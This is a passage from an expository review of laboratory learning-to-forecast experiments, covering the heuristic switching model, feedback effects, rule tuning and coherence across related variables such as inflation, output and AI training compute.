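The best possible score is 0, and large errors worsen the score far more than small ones, just as they reduced participants' pay far more. The parameter η (eta) sets how much earlier errors count. If it is 0, only the latest error counts, while at 0.7 the error before that counts 70% as much, the one before that 49%, and so on.

The model then updates the weights:

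n(new) = δ × n(old) + (1 − δ) × exp(βU) ÷ (sum of exp(βU) over the four rules)

The fraction at the end is a rule's target share, meaning its share among people who are reconsidering. The parameter β (beta), called the intensity of choice, controls how strongly those people prefer rules with better scores. When β is 0, they split equally among the four rules, and when it is extremely large, they all pick the one with the best score. The parameter δ (delta), called inertia, is the fraction of people who keep their rule in a given period without reconsidering.

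Anufriev and Hommes chose β = 0.4, η = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 as their standard settings after some trial and error. Suppose the four rules each start with a weight of 0.25 and no earlier history, and their forecasts miss the new price by 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Error | Score U | exp(0.4U) | Target share | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.53 | 0.278 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.670 | 0.35 | 0.260 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.202 | 0.11 | 0.236 |
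| 3 | −9 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.226 |

In this model, only a tenth of people reconsider their rule each period. More than half of those who do choose the rule with no error, so the share of people using it rises from 0.25 to only about 0.28. If the rules kept making the same errors, the best rule's share would take eight periods to pass one half. A single good forecast therefore changes little, but a trend that lasts ten periods can change which rule most people use.

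The effect of a given β depends on the units of the forecast. When β is 0.4 and two rules have errors of 1 and 2, people who reconsider are about three times as likely to choose the better rule as the worse one. With errors of 10 and 20, nobody chooses the worse rule, even though its error is still only twice as large. A β used for a price near 60 therefore can't simply be applied to an indicator measured in trillions.

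### How well the model fits

Anufriev and Hommes tested the model on all 20 markets by predicting one price at a time. They gave the four rules equal weights at the start. For each prediction, they calculated the rules' forecasts and weights from the actual prices so far, combined these to predict the next price, and compared the prediction with the actual price. The table shows the mean squared error (the average of the squared prediction errors) for five of the markets. "Fixed mix" means each rule keeps a weight of 0.25 throughout.

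| Market | Everyone forecasts the fundamental value | Best of the four rules alone | Fixed mix | Switching model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow climb | 10.82 | 0.04 (adaptive) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Lasting swings | 9.32 | 0.66 (anchoring) | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Shrinking swings | 301 | 66 (anchoring) | 68 | 41 |
| No robots, large swings | 572 | 159 (anchoring) | 141 | 86 |
| Bubble, ceiling of 1,000 | 138,314 | 2,909 (strong trend) | 7,460 | 2,931 |

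Assuming that everyone knows the fundamental value gives by far the worst predictions in every market. That assumption is easy to beat, though, because the participants' prices plainly did not stay at the fundamental value, and a model that uses the last price has a large advantage.

The fixed mix is harder to beat, since averaging several forecasts often reduces errors even without any learning. The switching model with its standard settings beats it in all 20 markets, often by a wide margin. This is the best evidence in these data that changing the weights helps.

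With its standard settings, the model beats the market's best single rule in 14 of the 20 markets. This is a hard test, because nobody could have known beforehand which rule would be best. The model wins in 11 of the 14 markets from 2005, which were the source of its four rules, but in only three of the six from 2008. When Anufriev and Hommes chose the parameters separately for each market, the model beat the best of its four rules in 19 of the 20, but having three adjustable parameters makes that easier.

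The fitted parameters also vary widely. In the market with lasting swings, the best memory was 0.05, and in one with a fundamental value of 40 it was 0.96. For several markets, the best β was 10, the highest value tested. High memory and high inertia both make the weights change slowly, so it is hard to tell them apart from a series of 50 prices. The data support slow switching better than they support any particular values of β, η and δ.

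Anufriev and Hommes also tested the model on prices they hadn't used to choose its parameters. They compared it with an AR(2) model, a standard statistical equation that predicts the next price from a constant and the last two prices. The AR(2) model also has three parameters, but it doesn't explain why people forecast as they do. The researchers fitted the models to about 40 periods, predicted prices one and two periods ahead, then moved the window forward and repeated this until the end of the session.

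The AR(2) model beat both versions of the switching model in only five of the 40 comparisons. In one market where the swings grew towards the end, the AR(2) model's average squared error two periods ahead was 203, compared with 9.5 for the switching model with standard settings. An AR(2) model fitted to small swings keeps the same coefficients when the swings grow, whereas the switching model can shift weight to another rule. The averages cover only about seven forecasts per market, so a single turning point can determine which model has the lower error.

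### How a popular rule makes itself accurate

In the earlier market, the last two prices were 60 and 63, and there were no robots or shocks. The table shows where the price would end up if everyone used either the adaptive rule or the strong trend-following rule for the next two periods, and how far each rule's forecast, made now, would miss it. It leaves out the anchoring-and-adjustment rule, whose forecast depends on the whole history.

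| Rule everyone uses | Price two periods later | Error of adaptive forecast (63.1) | Error of weak trend forecast (64.2) | Error of strong trend forecast (66.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 62.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Strong trend-following | 70.7 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

The same three forecasts rank in opposite orders in the two markets. If everyone uses the adaptive rule, the price barely moves and the adaptive forecast is almost perfect. If everyone follows the trend strongly, the price rises so much that the adaptive forecast earns nothing, while the strong trend forecast earns about 35 cents of a possible 50. A participant in that market who rightly doubted that the share was worth more than 60, and forecast accordingly, would lose money.

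In the switching model, when many people use a rule, their forecasts move the price towards the path that the rule forecasts well, so its score improves and more people adopt it. This feedback loop is stronger when the outcome depends heavily on near-term forecasts. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2021), in *Asset price volatility and investment horizons*, found that participants coordinated on self-fulfilling trend extrapolation when the investors in the market had short horizons.

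The loop that sustains trend-following eventually ends because a price can't rise forever. In the 2008 markets, one reason was that forecasts were capped at 1,000. If all six participants forecast 1,000, the price reaches its maximum of (1,000 + 3) ÷ 1.05, or 955. The increases that trend-followers were extrapolating then stop, and everyone who forecast 1,000 is at least 45 too high.

Anufriev and Hommes show how the model's weights change in one of these markets. As the price rose for more than 25 periods, the weight on the strong trend-following rule climbed above 90%. When the price reached the ceiling, that weight fell quickly, and the anchoring-and-adjustment rule became dominant while the price crashed and then swung up and down.

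The anchoring-and-adjustment rule does well around turning points because half of its starting level comes from the long-run average. If a price has just risen from 890 to 900 and has averaged 400 over the whole session, the strong trend-following rule gives 913, but the anchoring-and-adjustment rule gives 660. That forecast is far too low during a long boom, so few people use the rule then.

In a 2005 market where the price swings died down, the strong trend-following rule had the most weight for about the first 20 periods. Memory and inertia kept it in the lead even after the price reversed at about period 12. The anchoring-and-adjustment rule led during the swings that followed. The adaptive rule was the worst of the four until about period 30, but it had the largest weight by the end because it forecasts well when a price is calm.

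This succession describes the weights in the model, which Anufriev and Hommes calculated from the prices, not by counting how many participants used each rule in each period. The model could reproduce a group's prices well even if its six participants were doing something else, such as gradually changing their coefficients.

### Why the starting point matters

A system is path-dependent if its early history affects what happens later, even when nothing else differs. Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolution of market heuristics*, used simulations to show that the switching model is path-dependent. They kept the standard parameters and the same random shocks, and changed only the first two prices and the starting weights. This time they gave the model no further prices from the experiment, so it generated the remaining prices itself.

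| First two prices | Adaptive | Weak trend | Strong trend | Anchoring | What the simulated price does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 50.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Climbs slowly towards 60 |
| 51, 54 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Keeps swinging |
| 44, 48 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | Swings widely, then settles |

The model can produce all three patterns with one set of parameters, which no single rule did. If a market happens to begin with a steep rise and several trend-followers, their forecasts prolong the rise and other forecasters start following the trend too. If it begins quietly, trend-following brings no advantage and the price drifts towards 60.

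The simulations show that this could explain the differences between the seven identical markets, but they don't establish that it did. Anufriev and Hommes chose the starting weights to match the first few periods of each market, and nobody had measured which rules the participants were using at the start.

The simulations also reproduce the shape of the swings better than their timing. In the market with shrinking swings, the mean squared error over the session was 29.5, while predicting 60 in every period would have given 22.0. The simulated price was often high when the real one was low. For the slow climb, which had no swings to mistime, the error was only 0.45, compared with 18.0 for a constant 60. A forecaster could use the model to anticipate swings, but it is less reliable for predicting when a price will turn.

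Path dependence also has limits in the model. When the price is near 60, all four rules forecast about equally well, so their weights drift back towards 0.25 each. Anufriev and Hommes calculated that an equal mix of the rules returns the price to 60 after a small disturbance. Without random shocks, all three of their simulated markets would eventually settle at 60, and the starting point would affect only how the price got there. The lasting swings therefore seem to depend on the small shocks that Hommes and colleagues added to the price.

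That result depends on which rules are in the model. If the only rules are strong trend-following and anchoring-and-adjustment, an equal mix of the two is unstable once γ exceeds about 1.1, and the swings continue without any shocks. A longer memory makes the swings smaller, because people remember how badly the trend-following rule did at the last turning point.

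## Do individuals really switch rules, and does it depend on feedback?

The switching model fits prices in many laboratory markets, but prices alone can't show whether individuals switch rules. A group's prices could look much the same whether two of its six members switched to trend-following or all six slightly raised their extrapolation coefficients.

### A direct test

Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2018), in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model*, studied choices without forecasting. In groups of ten, 80 people in Sydney, mostly economics and finance students, repeatedly chose between two investments, A and B. They saw the past profits of both, including the one they had not chosen. They knew that profits depended on everyone's choices and on chance, but not how.

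A hidden number, x, stood for the distance between a price and its fundamental value:

x now = 2.1 × (share choosing B) × x before + small random shock

A's profit rose with x² and B's fell. A represented a costly rule that stabilises the market, such as working out what a share is worth, and B represented a cheap rule that does well while the market is calm. x grew if five or more of the ten chose B and shrank otherwise.

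Each person played 40 rounds in which A had a low cost and 40 in which it had a high cost. With x at zero, B paid 0.1 more than A in the low-cost rounds and 8 more (9 against 1) in the high-cost rounds. The switching model predicts a cycle in the high-cost rounds, in which people drift to B while x is small, x grows until A pays better, and then people switch quickly to A and x falls sharply. All eight high-cost groups went through two or three of these cycles in their first 20 high-cost rounds. In the last 20, the cycles disappeared and x moved irregularly.

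Anufriev and colleagues estimated that the intensity of choice, β (how strongly people prefer the better-scoring option), was between 0.08 and 0.17 in the high-cost groups and between 2.36 and 11.35 in the low-cost groups. The high-cost estimates imply a response so weak that about a third of the group would choose A next even after a round in which B paid 9 and A paid 1.

They concluded that people respond less to profits when the environment is unstable. But much of this difference in responsiveness may be a matter of units. A rough calculation from the reported values of x suggests that the difference in profit between A and B varied about 50 times as much in the high-cost groups, and β was about 50 times smaller. In both settings, increasing the profit difference by one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of choosing the better option. People may have judged each profit difference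 relative to the ones they were used to seeing.

Judging profit gaps by their usual size can't be the whole explanation. In two longer high-cost sessions, with 33 people and 60 rounds each, the standard deviation of the profit differences fell from about 5 to about 3 as the session went on. That alone should have raised the estimated β, but β fell. People seem to have become more cautious, perhaps because they had noticed that one round's profits did little to predict the next round's.

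The estimates come from group totals, so they don't show whether everyone became more cautious or some people stopped responding altogether. In many rounds of the long sessions, about half the group changed option, but people choosing at random between two options would also change about half the time. The computer also scored the options for participants, whereas someone forecasting a price sees only their own error and has to work out how a rule they didn't use would have done. So the experiment supports the part of the switching model that says people move towards options with better recent scores, but it doesn't show that people keep scores for several forecasting rules in their heads.

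### Positive and negative feedback

Heemeijer and colleagues (2009) ran two kinds of market that differed only in the sign of the feedback. Anufriev, Hommes and Makarewicz (2019), in *Simple Forecasting Heuristics that Make us Smart*, describe the experiment and reanalyse its data. If M is the average forecast, the prices were:

positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21) × (M − 60) + small shock

negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21) × (M − 60) + small shock

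Six people in each market forecast the next price for 50 periods and knew which kind of feedback they faced. With negative feedback, the price swung for six or seven periods and then settled near 60. With positive feedback, it kept swinging in four of the seven markets and reached 60 only towards the end in the other three. Yet participants' forecasts came close together sooner with positive feedback, after two or three periods.

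Suppose everyone forecasts 70. With positive feedback the price is 69.5, so they are all nearly right and have little reason to change. With negative feedback the price is 50.5, and everyone is wrong by 19.5. If they then use the adaptive rule with a weight of 0.5, they forecast 60.2 and the price is 59.8, an error of less than 0.5.

Trend-following does badly in the negative-feedback market. If everyone uses it there, the swings grow whenever γ is above 0.025. In the positive-feedback market, they grow only when γ is above 1.05, the same limit as in the earlier asset markets.

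The rules that Heemeijer and colleagues estimated for individuals fit this pattern. Trend-following was common with positive feedback and rare with negative feedback. But different people took part in the two kinds of market, so the contrast doesn't show anyone switching. Since participants knew the type of feedback, some may have started with a suitable rule and kept it.

Bao and colleagues (2012) changed the fundamental value during the session, from 56 to 41 and later to 62. With negative feedback, forecasters stopped agreeing after each change, and the price then settled quickly at the new value. With positive feedback, the forecasts stayed close together while the price drifted past the new value. Forecasters can therefore keep agreeing with each other after the facts behind their forecasts have changed.

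A switching model with only two rules, adaptive and trend-following, can reproduce the price patterns under both kinds of feedback. The economists who fitted it to the Heemeijer markets assumed that only a tenth of people keep their rule without reconsidering it in any period, while the standard settings for the earlier asset markets assume nine-tenths. If such different switching rates can both match average prices, we can infer little from those prices about how often individuals switch.

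### Adjusting one rule

People might instead keep one flexible rule and tune it. Anufriev and colleagues built a model in which each simulated person has 20 versions of the same rule:

F = wL + (1 − w)F′ + γ(L − P)

As before, L and P are the last two prices and F′ is the person's previous forecast. The rule combines the adaptive and trend-following rules, and its versions differ only in w and γ.

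A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, updates the versions after every price. It copies the versions that would have forecast that price well, changes some of the copies at random and swaps values of γ between them. A new copy is kept only if it would have forecast the price better than a randomly chosen old version. The simulated person then picks one of the 20, usually an accurate one. Anufriev and colleagues offer this as a convenient statistical description and don't claim that people think this way.

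In simulations of the Heemeijer markets, the median person ended with w near 0.9 and γ near 0.6 under positive feedback, and with w near 0.5 and γ near 0 under negative feedback. When the fundamental value changed during the session, the median γ under positive feedback rose to about 0.9. Most of the learning happened in the first 15 periods, and freezing each person's 20 versions after that hardly changed how well the model fitted the Heemeijer data.

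The table shows how well several models predicted each participant's next forecast from the data so far. The figures are mean squared errors, and "shifting" means the fundamental value changed during the session.

| Model | Negative feedback | Positive feedback | Negative, shifting | Positive, shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, w = 0.75 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| Trend-following, γ = 1 | 35.6 | 4.2 | 121.3 | 2.2 |
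| Switching, two rules | 15.1 | 4.2 | 23.8 | 2.0 |
| Switching, four rules | 22.4 | 4.1 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Genetic algorithm, γ from 0 to 1.1 | 25.0 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 2.0 |

Tuning doesn't beat switching here. With positive feedback, every model that includes trend-following does about equally well, and with negative feedback the plain adaptive rule does best. In all four settings, the genetic algorithm does come closer than either switching model to matching how much the six participants disagreed. It also does far better than the four-rule switching model at simulating a whole negative-feedback session from the first period. But for a single person's next forecast, these data can't distinguish someone who switches rules from someone who gradually changes γ.

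Another possibility is that people balance using a rule that works (exploitation) against trying new ones (exploration). *Heuristic Switching Model and Exploration-Exploitation Algorithm to describe long-run expectations in LtFEs* (Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena, 2019) compares such an algorithm with the switching model for longer-term forecasts.

### Reacting only to surprises

In *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, Pei (2025) asks when people change w, the weight in the adaptive rule. Two errors in the same direction suggest that w is too low, because the forecaster is correcting too little, while errors in opposite directions suggest that it is too high. Someone who minimises errors adjusts w after any error, but someone who minimises surprises adjusts it only when the error is larger than they expected, which takes less effort.

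Pei analysed 41,490 forecasts by 801 students in 18 learning-to-forecast experiments, 12 with positive feedback and six with negative. Both versions of the test favoured surprises in 15 experiments, and only one version did in the other three. Students were more likely to adjust w in the right direction after a large error than after a small one.

Pei's test could mistake random variation for learning. Pei calculates w by dividing the change in a person's forecast by their last error. Suppose someone's w is constant apart from some random variation. If they happen to correct too little once, their next error is more likely to be in the same direction, and their next correction will probably be larger simply because it is back to normal, which looks like learning. Dividing by a very small error also makes w erratic, which could hide any pattern after small errors and look like a tolerance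 for them. Pei rejects a constant w partly because the calculated value stayed exactly the same in only 3% of cases, but a little randomness would have the same effect. The comparison also leaves out the switching model. In three positive-feedback experiments the average w was above 1, meaning that students forecast beyond the last price, which looks more like trend-following.

Professional forecasters behaved differently when Pei applied the same test to 21 variables in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1980 to 2024. Their forecasts were consistent with minimising surprises for only two variables and with minimising errors for seven. For ten, they did the opposite of what the surprise theory predicts, for example by adjusting more readily after smaller errors.

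Pei attributes the difference to professionals having the expertise and software to keep reducing their errors, while students must make about 50 forecasts in two hours. The groups differ in other ways too. The students earned money for accuracy and could see their whole record, whereas the professionals' survey pays nothing for accuracy and shows them only their last forecast and its outcome. The professionals also supplied an average of three to six usable observations each, compared with about 48 per student, so their results are weak evidence of how any one of them learns.

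### Series that forecasts cannot move

Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, asked people to forecast series that their forecasts could not affect. Each new value was ρ times the last one plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. When ρ is 0, values are purely random, and when ρ is 1, the effect of each shock is permanent. In the main experiment, 270 people saw 40 past values and then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, with bonuses for accuracy.

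Landier and colleagues found that a typical forecast was close to 0.75 times the best statistical forecast, plus 0.25 times the person's own earlier forecast for the same date, plus 0.46 times the latest surprise. The surprise is the latest value minus the best statistical forecast of it. The table applies this formula to a series that has been at 0 and jumps to 20, for someone who had expected it to stay at 0.

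| ρ | Best forecast | Typical forecast | Equivalent γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −0.54 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 18 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 0.21 |

Landier and colleagues call this extrapolation because people overreact to the latest surprise, but the person forecasts a further rise only in the last row. In the other two rows, they expect the series to fall back, but not far enough. People clearly noticed how persistent their series was, so, as in the chart experiments, no single γ describes them.

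Participants did not improve with practice, and their biases were no smaller in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20. Their average scores were 26% below those of a forecaster who re-estimates a simple statistical model every round. There was no strong evidence that people changed their view of the series after a long run in one direction. The results were similar when the researchers linked the series to GDP or inflation, and when they recruited computer science and engineering students from MIT.

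One reason may be that the errors gave people little to learn from. When ρ is 0.6, the typical forecast after this jump is too high by 6, but even a perfect forecaster would usually miss by about 20. In the negative-feedback markets, by contrast, a good rule almost eliminated the huge errors that a bad rule produced.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2017) summarise two older studies that differ on whether individuals change how they forecast. Dominitz and Manski (2011) found that people form expectations of stock returns in different ways, but that each person's way is stable. Schmalensee (1976) found that people adjusted their forecasts more slowly around turning points, so the strength of their response changed.

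### Does this carry over to technology?

Forecasts can affect the technology they predict. If companies expect demand for computing power to grow quickly, they may build more data centres, which makes that growth more likely. An industry target can have the same effect if suppliers all plan for the same rate of progress. But the extra data centres may also push the price of computing below what the companies expected. The same optimism can therefore create positive feedback for the amount of computing power and negative feedback for its price.

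The laboratory feedback was also very strong. When everyone's forecast rose by 10, the price rose by about 9.5, so a group that forecast 10 too high missed by only about 0.5. If an indicator rose by only 1, the same group would miss by 9, and following the trend would no longer make the forecast accurate. Investment also takes time, so a forecast made today can hardly change how much computing power exists next year, though it may change how much exists several years later. None of these experiments had such a delay, so they can't show whether people would recognise the effect of their own earlier forecasts.

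Technology forecasters also see far fewer of their errors. The genetic algorithm needed about 15 periods to find suitable coefficients, which would be about 15 years for someone who makes one forecast a year. Many benchmarks reach their ceiling sooner. Someone who answers a single survey about AI has no errors to learn from. Forecasters could instead test rules on past data, but participants in Landier and colleagues' experiment made systematic errors even with 40 past values to study.

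One person's forecast barely affects a benchmark score, so the experiments without feedback are the better guide there, although Landier and colleagues' series had no steady upward trend. Those experiments suggest that a person's rule depends on the series they see and changes little with practice. Positive feedback is more plausible for training compute or investment, and agreement among forecasters is less reliable in those cases, because people in the positive-feedback markets soon agreed on prices far from the fundamental value.

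## Do people use one rule for related variables?

Most of the experiments so far gave people one series at a time, or several series with no stated connection. But technology indicators are often linked. For example, the compute used to train a model equals the amount spent on training multiplied by the computation each dollar buys.

Someone who forecasts all three indicators could be using "one rule" in three senses. They might use the same form of rule each time, such as trend-following. They might also use the same coefficient, continuing the same fraction of every trend. Or their forecasts might be coherent, meaning the forecasts fit the known relation between the indicators. People can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

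### One rule can contradict itself

Training compute equals spending multiplied by computation per dollar. Suppose that over the past year spending rose from 1 to 2 and computation per dollar rose from 1 to 1.4, so compute rose from 1 to 2.8. A forecaster applies the trend-following rule to all three variables with γ = 0.5.

| Indicator | Last two values | Forecast, ordinary scale | Forecast, log scale |
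|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1, 2 | 2.5 | 2.83 |
| Computation per dollar | 1, 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.66 |
| Compute, forecast directly | 1, 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.69 |
| Compute, from the other two forecasts | | 4.0 | 4.69 |

On the ordinary scale, the three forecasts can't all come true, even though the forecaster used the same rule and coefficient for each. Spending of 2.5 at 1.6 units per dollar buys 4.0 units of compute, not the 3.7 forecast. The gap always equals γ(1 + γ) times the last change in spending times the last change in computation per dollar, here 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the forecaster continues the trends in full (γ = 1), the gap grows to 0.8. The naive rule leaves no gap because it repeats the last observed values, which are consistent with each other.

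Compute is the product of two inputs, so on a log scale it is their sum. Halving the growth of both inputs on that scale therefore halves the growth of compute, and the forecasts are coherent for any γ shared by all three variables.

Forecasts can be coherent without a shared γ, though. A forecaster might expect budgets to tighten while chips keep improving, and use γ = 0.5 for spending and γ = 1 for computation per dollar. The forecasts are then 2.83 and 1.96, which imply compute of 5.54, equivalent to a γ of about 0.66 for compute.

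For quantities that add up, full trend-following on the ordinary scale keeps the forecasts consistent. Suppose a company's revenue from one product rises from 1 to 2 while revenue from another stays at 1, so the total rises from 2 to 3. Full trend-following on the ordinary scale gives forecasts of 3 and 1 for the products and 4 for the total. On a log scale, it gives 4 and 1 for the products but 4.5 for the total, when the products add up to 5.

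A small gap isn't always a mistake, because people may be reporting averages over many possible futures, and the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. For example, someone who thinks a surge in spending would make chips scarce and expensive could reasonably give an average for compute below 4.0.

### Adding a second, informative series

When no exact formula links two indicators, people have to judge how strongly the indicators are related in order to forecast them coherently. *Expectation Formation with Correlated Variables* (He and Kučinskas, 2024) tested how well people do this. In the Baseline treatment, participants forecast a variable, A, from its own past values. In the Correlated treatment, they also saw a second variable, B, which helped to predict A.

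According to the experiment's registration, *Complexity and Under-vs. Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (He and Kučinskas, 2019), the 978 online participants first saw 40 past values and then made 40 forecasts, each for the next value of A. After each forecast, they saw the actual value of A, and of B if their treatment included it. They could earn up to $8 for accuracy, but earned nothing for a round if their error was 10 or more.

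Baseline had two versions, one in which A's movements faded quickly and one in which they persisted. The Correlated treatment had four versions, which combined low or high persistence with a weak or strong correlation between A and B. He and Kučinskas chose the numbers so that someone who used all the available information could forecast A equally well in both treatments.

Participants forecast A less accurately in the Correlated treatment. They also underreacted more, meaning their forecasts moved less in response to news than the best forecast would. He and Kučinskas then estimated how strongly participants thought A and B were correlated. This perceived correlation was too low and hardly depended on whether the actual correlation was weak or strong.

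*Complexity and Expectation Formation* (He and Kučinskas, 2019), an earlier draft, also reports that people overreacted to A but underreacted to B. Suppose both variables are 10 above their averages, and the best forecast of A gives A a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 0.3, which puts A at 8 above its average. Someone who uses weights of 0.6 and 0.1 forecasts 7. Their forecast gives too much weight to A's own past, but it is still too low because it gives too little weight to B.

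He and Kučinskas originally registered the experiment as a test of complexity, and a busier screen might make anyone forecast worse. But someone who understood the relation should still have relied more on B when it was a better guide, even if they found the screen tiring.

In other settings, neglecting a correlation makes people overreact. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2017) examined how people use information that is partly repeated, as when several news outlets carry the same story. Many participants counted the repeated information more than once. Most either fully accounted for the repetition or largely ignored it, so an average degree of neglect may describe few of them.

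Participants in the A and B experiment forecast only A, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used the same rule for B. The results suggest that a person who sees training compute plotted beside a benchmark score may still forecast the score mainly from its own past values. But the series had no built-in growth trend, and nobody told participants how the two variables were related.

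### Forecasting inflation and output side by side

In some learning-to-forecast experiments, each participant forecasts both inflation and the output gap every period. The output gap is how far an economy's production is above or below its normal level. The participants' forecasts help determine both variables in a simulated economy, where a higher output gap also pushes inflation up.

In *Forecast Error Information and Heterogeneous Expectations in Learning-to-Forecast Experiments*, Petersen (2014) ran nine such economies in Montreal, each with nine people and two runs of about 50 periods. In four of them, the main screen showed people their latest forecast errors. In the other five, they had to open another screen and work the errors out.

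Petersen compared four rules and concluded that the same one described both variables best. That rule is closely related to the adaptive rule. The table shows what share of their latest known error people corrected.

| | Inflation, first run | Inflation, second run | Output gap, first run | Output gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors not on main screen | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Errors on main screen | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

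When the errors were on the main screen, people in the first run corrected about 62% of an inflation error but 94% of an output error. In the second run, they corrected much more of an inflation error and less of an output error, although only the change for inflation was statistically clear. People seem to use the same form of rule for both variables, with different coefficients. That could be sensible, because the output gap swung much more widely than inflation and the best correction may differ between the two.

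Even the shared form is doubtful. A lower Akaike information criterion (AIC), one of Petersen's measures of fit, indicates a better fit, but the AIC also tends to be lower when a rule covers fewer forecasts. The error-correcting rule covered about 3% fewer forecasts than a rule that multiplies the last value by a constant. If we divide the AIC by the number of forecasts, the last-value rule does better for output in both runs, and the error-correcting rule is clearly better only for inflation in the first run.

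Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, gave 168 students in Canada the equations of a simulated economy and had them forecast in groups of seven for two runs of 30 periods. They then found which of eight rules came closest to each student's forecasts of each variable.

In the groups that saw no central bank forecasts, the most common rule for predicting the output gap gave equal weight to its last value and to the forecast that the equations implied. For inflation, most students either corrected their past errors or followed the trend. So at least some students must have used different types of rule for the two variables.

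That doesn't necessarily mean they thought about the variables differently. The method always selects one rule, even if two fit almost equally well. The trend-following and error-correcting rules also had an advantage, because the method used the best of 15 coefficients for each, while the other rules had none to adjust.

The same experiment gives clearer evidence about coherence. In some groups, the computerised central bank published forecasts of inflation and the output gap, while in others it published only an interest-rate forecast based on the same solution of the equations. Students could in principle have worked out the inflation and output-gap forecasts from the interest-rate forecast.

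The table shows how many of the students' forecasts were within 0.05 percentage points of the central bank's published or implied forecast. The last row shows how many were that close to the same solution when the bank published nothing.

| What the central bank published | Output gap | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and output forecasts | 25% | 38% |
| Interest-rate forecast only | 7% | 13% |
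| Nothing | 6% | 11% |

Students copied a useful number when they saw it, but they hardly ever worked it out from a related one. Not working it out was sometimes reasonable. About a quarter of the experienced students who saw interest-rate forecasts would have made larger errors in predicting inflation if they had used the implied inflation forecast, because too few other students were using it.

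In *Monetary policy under behavioral expectations*, Hommes, Massaro and Weber (2019) make the most direct claim that people treat the two variables alike. They ran 43 experimental economies in Amsterdam, each with six people and 50 periods. The central bank responded only to inflation in 21 economies, and to both inflation and the output gap in the other 22. They then applied the four-rule switching model from the earlier asset markets, with its standard settings.

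The weights on the four rules changed over time in much the same way for inflation and output. Hommes and colleagues infer that people form and change their expectations of the two variables in similar ways. They point out that people could instead have followed trends for one variable and used the adaptive rule for the other.

But, as in the asset markets, the model's weights come from the actual outcomes, not from the participants' forecasts. Similar weights therefore show that the same rules would have worked well for both variables, as we would expect when the two variables influence each other. To find out whether people used those rules, we compare the model with their forecasts. The table shows the mean squared difference between each model's prediction and the group's average forecast.

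| Model | Inflation, bank ignores output | Output gap, bank ignores output | Inflation, bank responds to both | Output gap, bank responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching among four rules | 0.072 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Best of the four rules alone | 0.106 | 0.180 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| Switching between naive and γ = 1 | 0.099 | 0.276 | 0.051 | 0.049 |

The four-rule model does best for both variables, which supports the claim that people used a similar mix of rules. The simpler model in the last row beats each individual rule for inflation, but for output it does worse than the best individual rule. Perhaps people continued trends more fully for inflation than for output.

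A group's mix of rules can be similar for two variables even if nobody in it uses the same rule for both. This would happen if half the people followed trends for inflation and used the adaptive rule for output, while the other half did the reverse.

None of the three papers compares, in its main text, the rule each person used for inflation with the rule they used for output. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen's classifications cover both variables for all 168 students, so they would allow that comparison. It would have to account for chance matches. If 60% of people follow trends for each variable and the rest use the adaptive rule, 52% would use the same rule for both even if their two choices were unrelated.

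### Three assets at once

In *How initial price history influences expectation formation in multi-asset experimental markets*, Kresta and Sedláková (2025) asked 75 Czech students to forecast the prices of three assets in each of 50 periods. There were six markets, each with 9 to 17 students. Every asset had a fundamental value of 200, and its price depended only on the forecasts for that asset and a small random shock.

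The students first saw ten past prices for each asset. Two of the assets had moved in opposite directions, while the third had been stable. The students read in the instructions that the assets were uncorrelated in the long term, but the same two kept moving in opposite directions in five of the six markets. Kresta and Sedláková conclude that the correlation in the price history influenced the students' expectations.

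The prices could have stayed correlated even if the students saw no connection between the assets. Suppose one asset has gone from 200 to 220 and the other from 200 to 180, and everyone adds the last change to the last price. They forecast 240 and 160, which produces prices of about 238 and 162. The two prices remain mirror images because people have applied the same rule to each one separately. The persistent correlation is therefore compatible with a shared rule and coefficient, and is little evidence of whether people linked the assets in their minds.

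The same explanation works for the third asset, whose price stayed closer to 200 on average than the other two in all six markets. When a price moves little at the start, a trend-following rule has little trend to extend.

Kresta and Sedláková call the study exploratory and did not estimate individual rules. The correlations may also be misleading, because prices that drift slowly can appear related by chance. In four of the 12 comparisons between the stable asset and the other two, the prices became strongly correlated even though their histories had shown no clear relation. In the chart experiments, people's forecasts for a line shifted with the other lines they had seen, even when the lines were unrelated.

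### Professional forecasters

Professional economic forecasters do seem to connect variables. *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2025) follows individual forecasters in a US business survey from 1998 to 2016. The survey asked for forecasts of 16 economic variables, from the next quarter to more than six years ahead.

For most variables, changes in a person's long-run forecast were correlated with changes in their short-run forecasts of output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. If forecasters extrapolated each variable only from its own past, their short-run forecasts of the other variables shouldn't have mattered after controlling for their short-run forecast of that variable.

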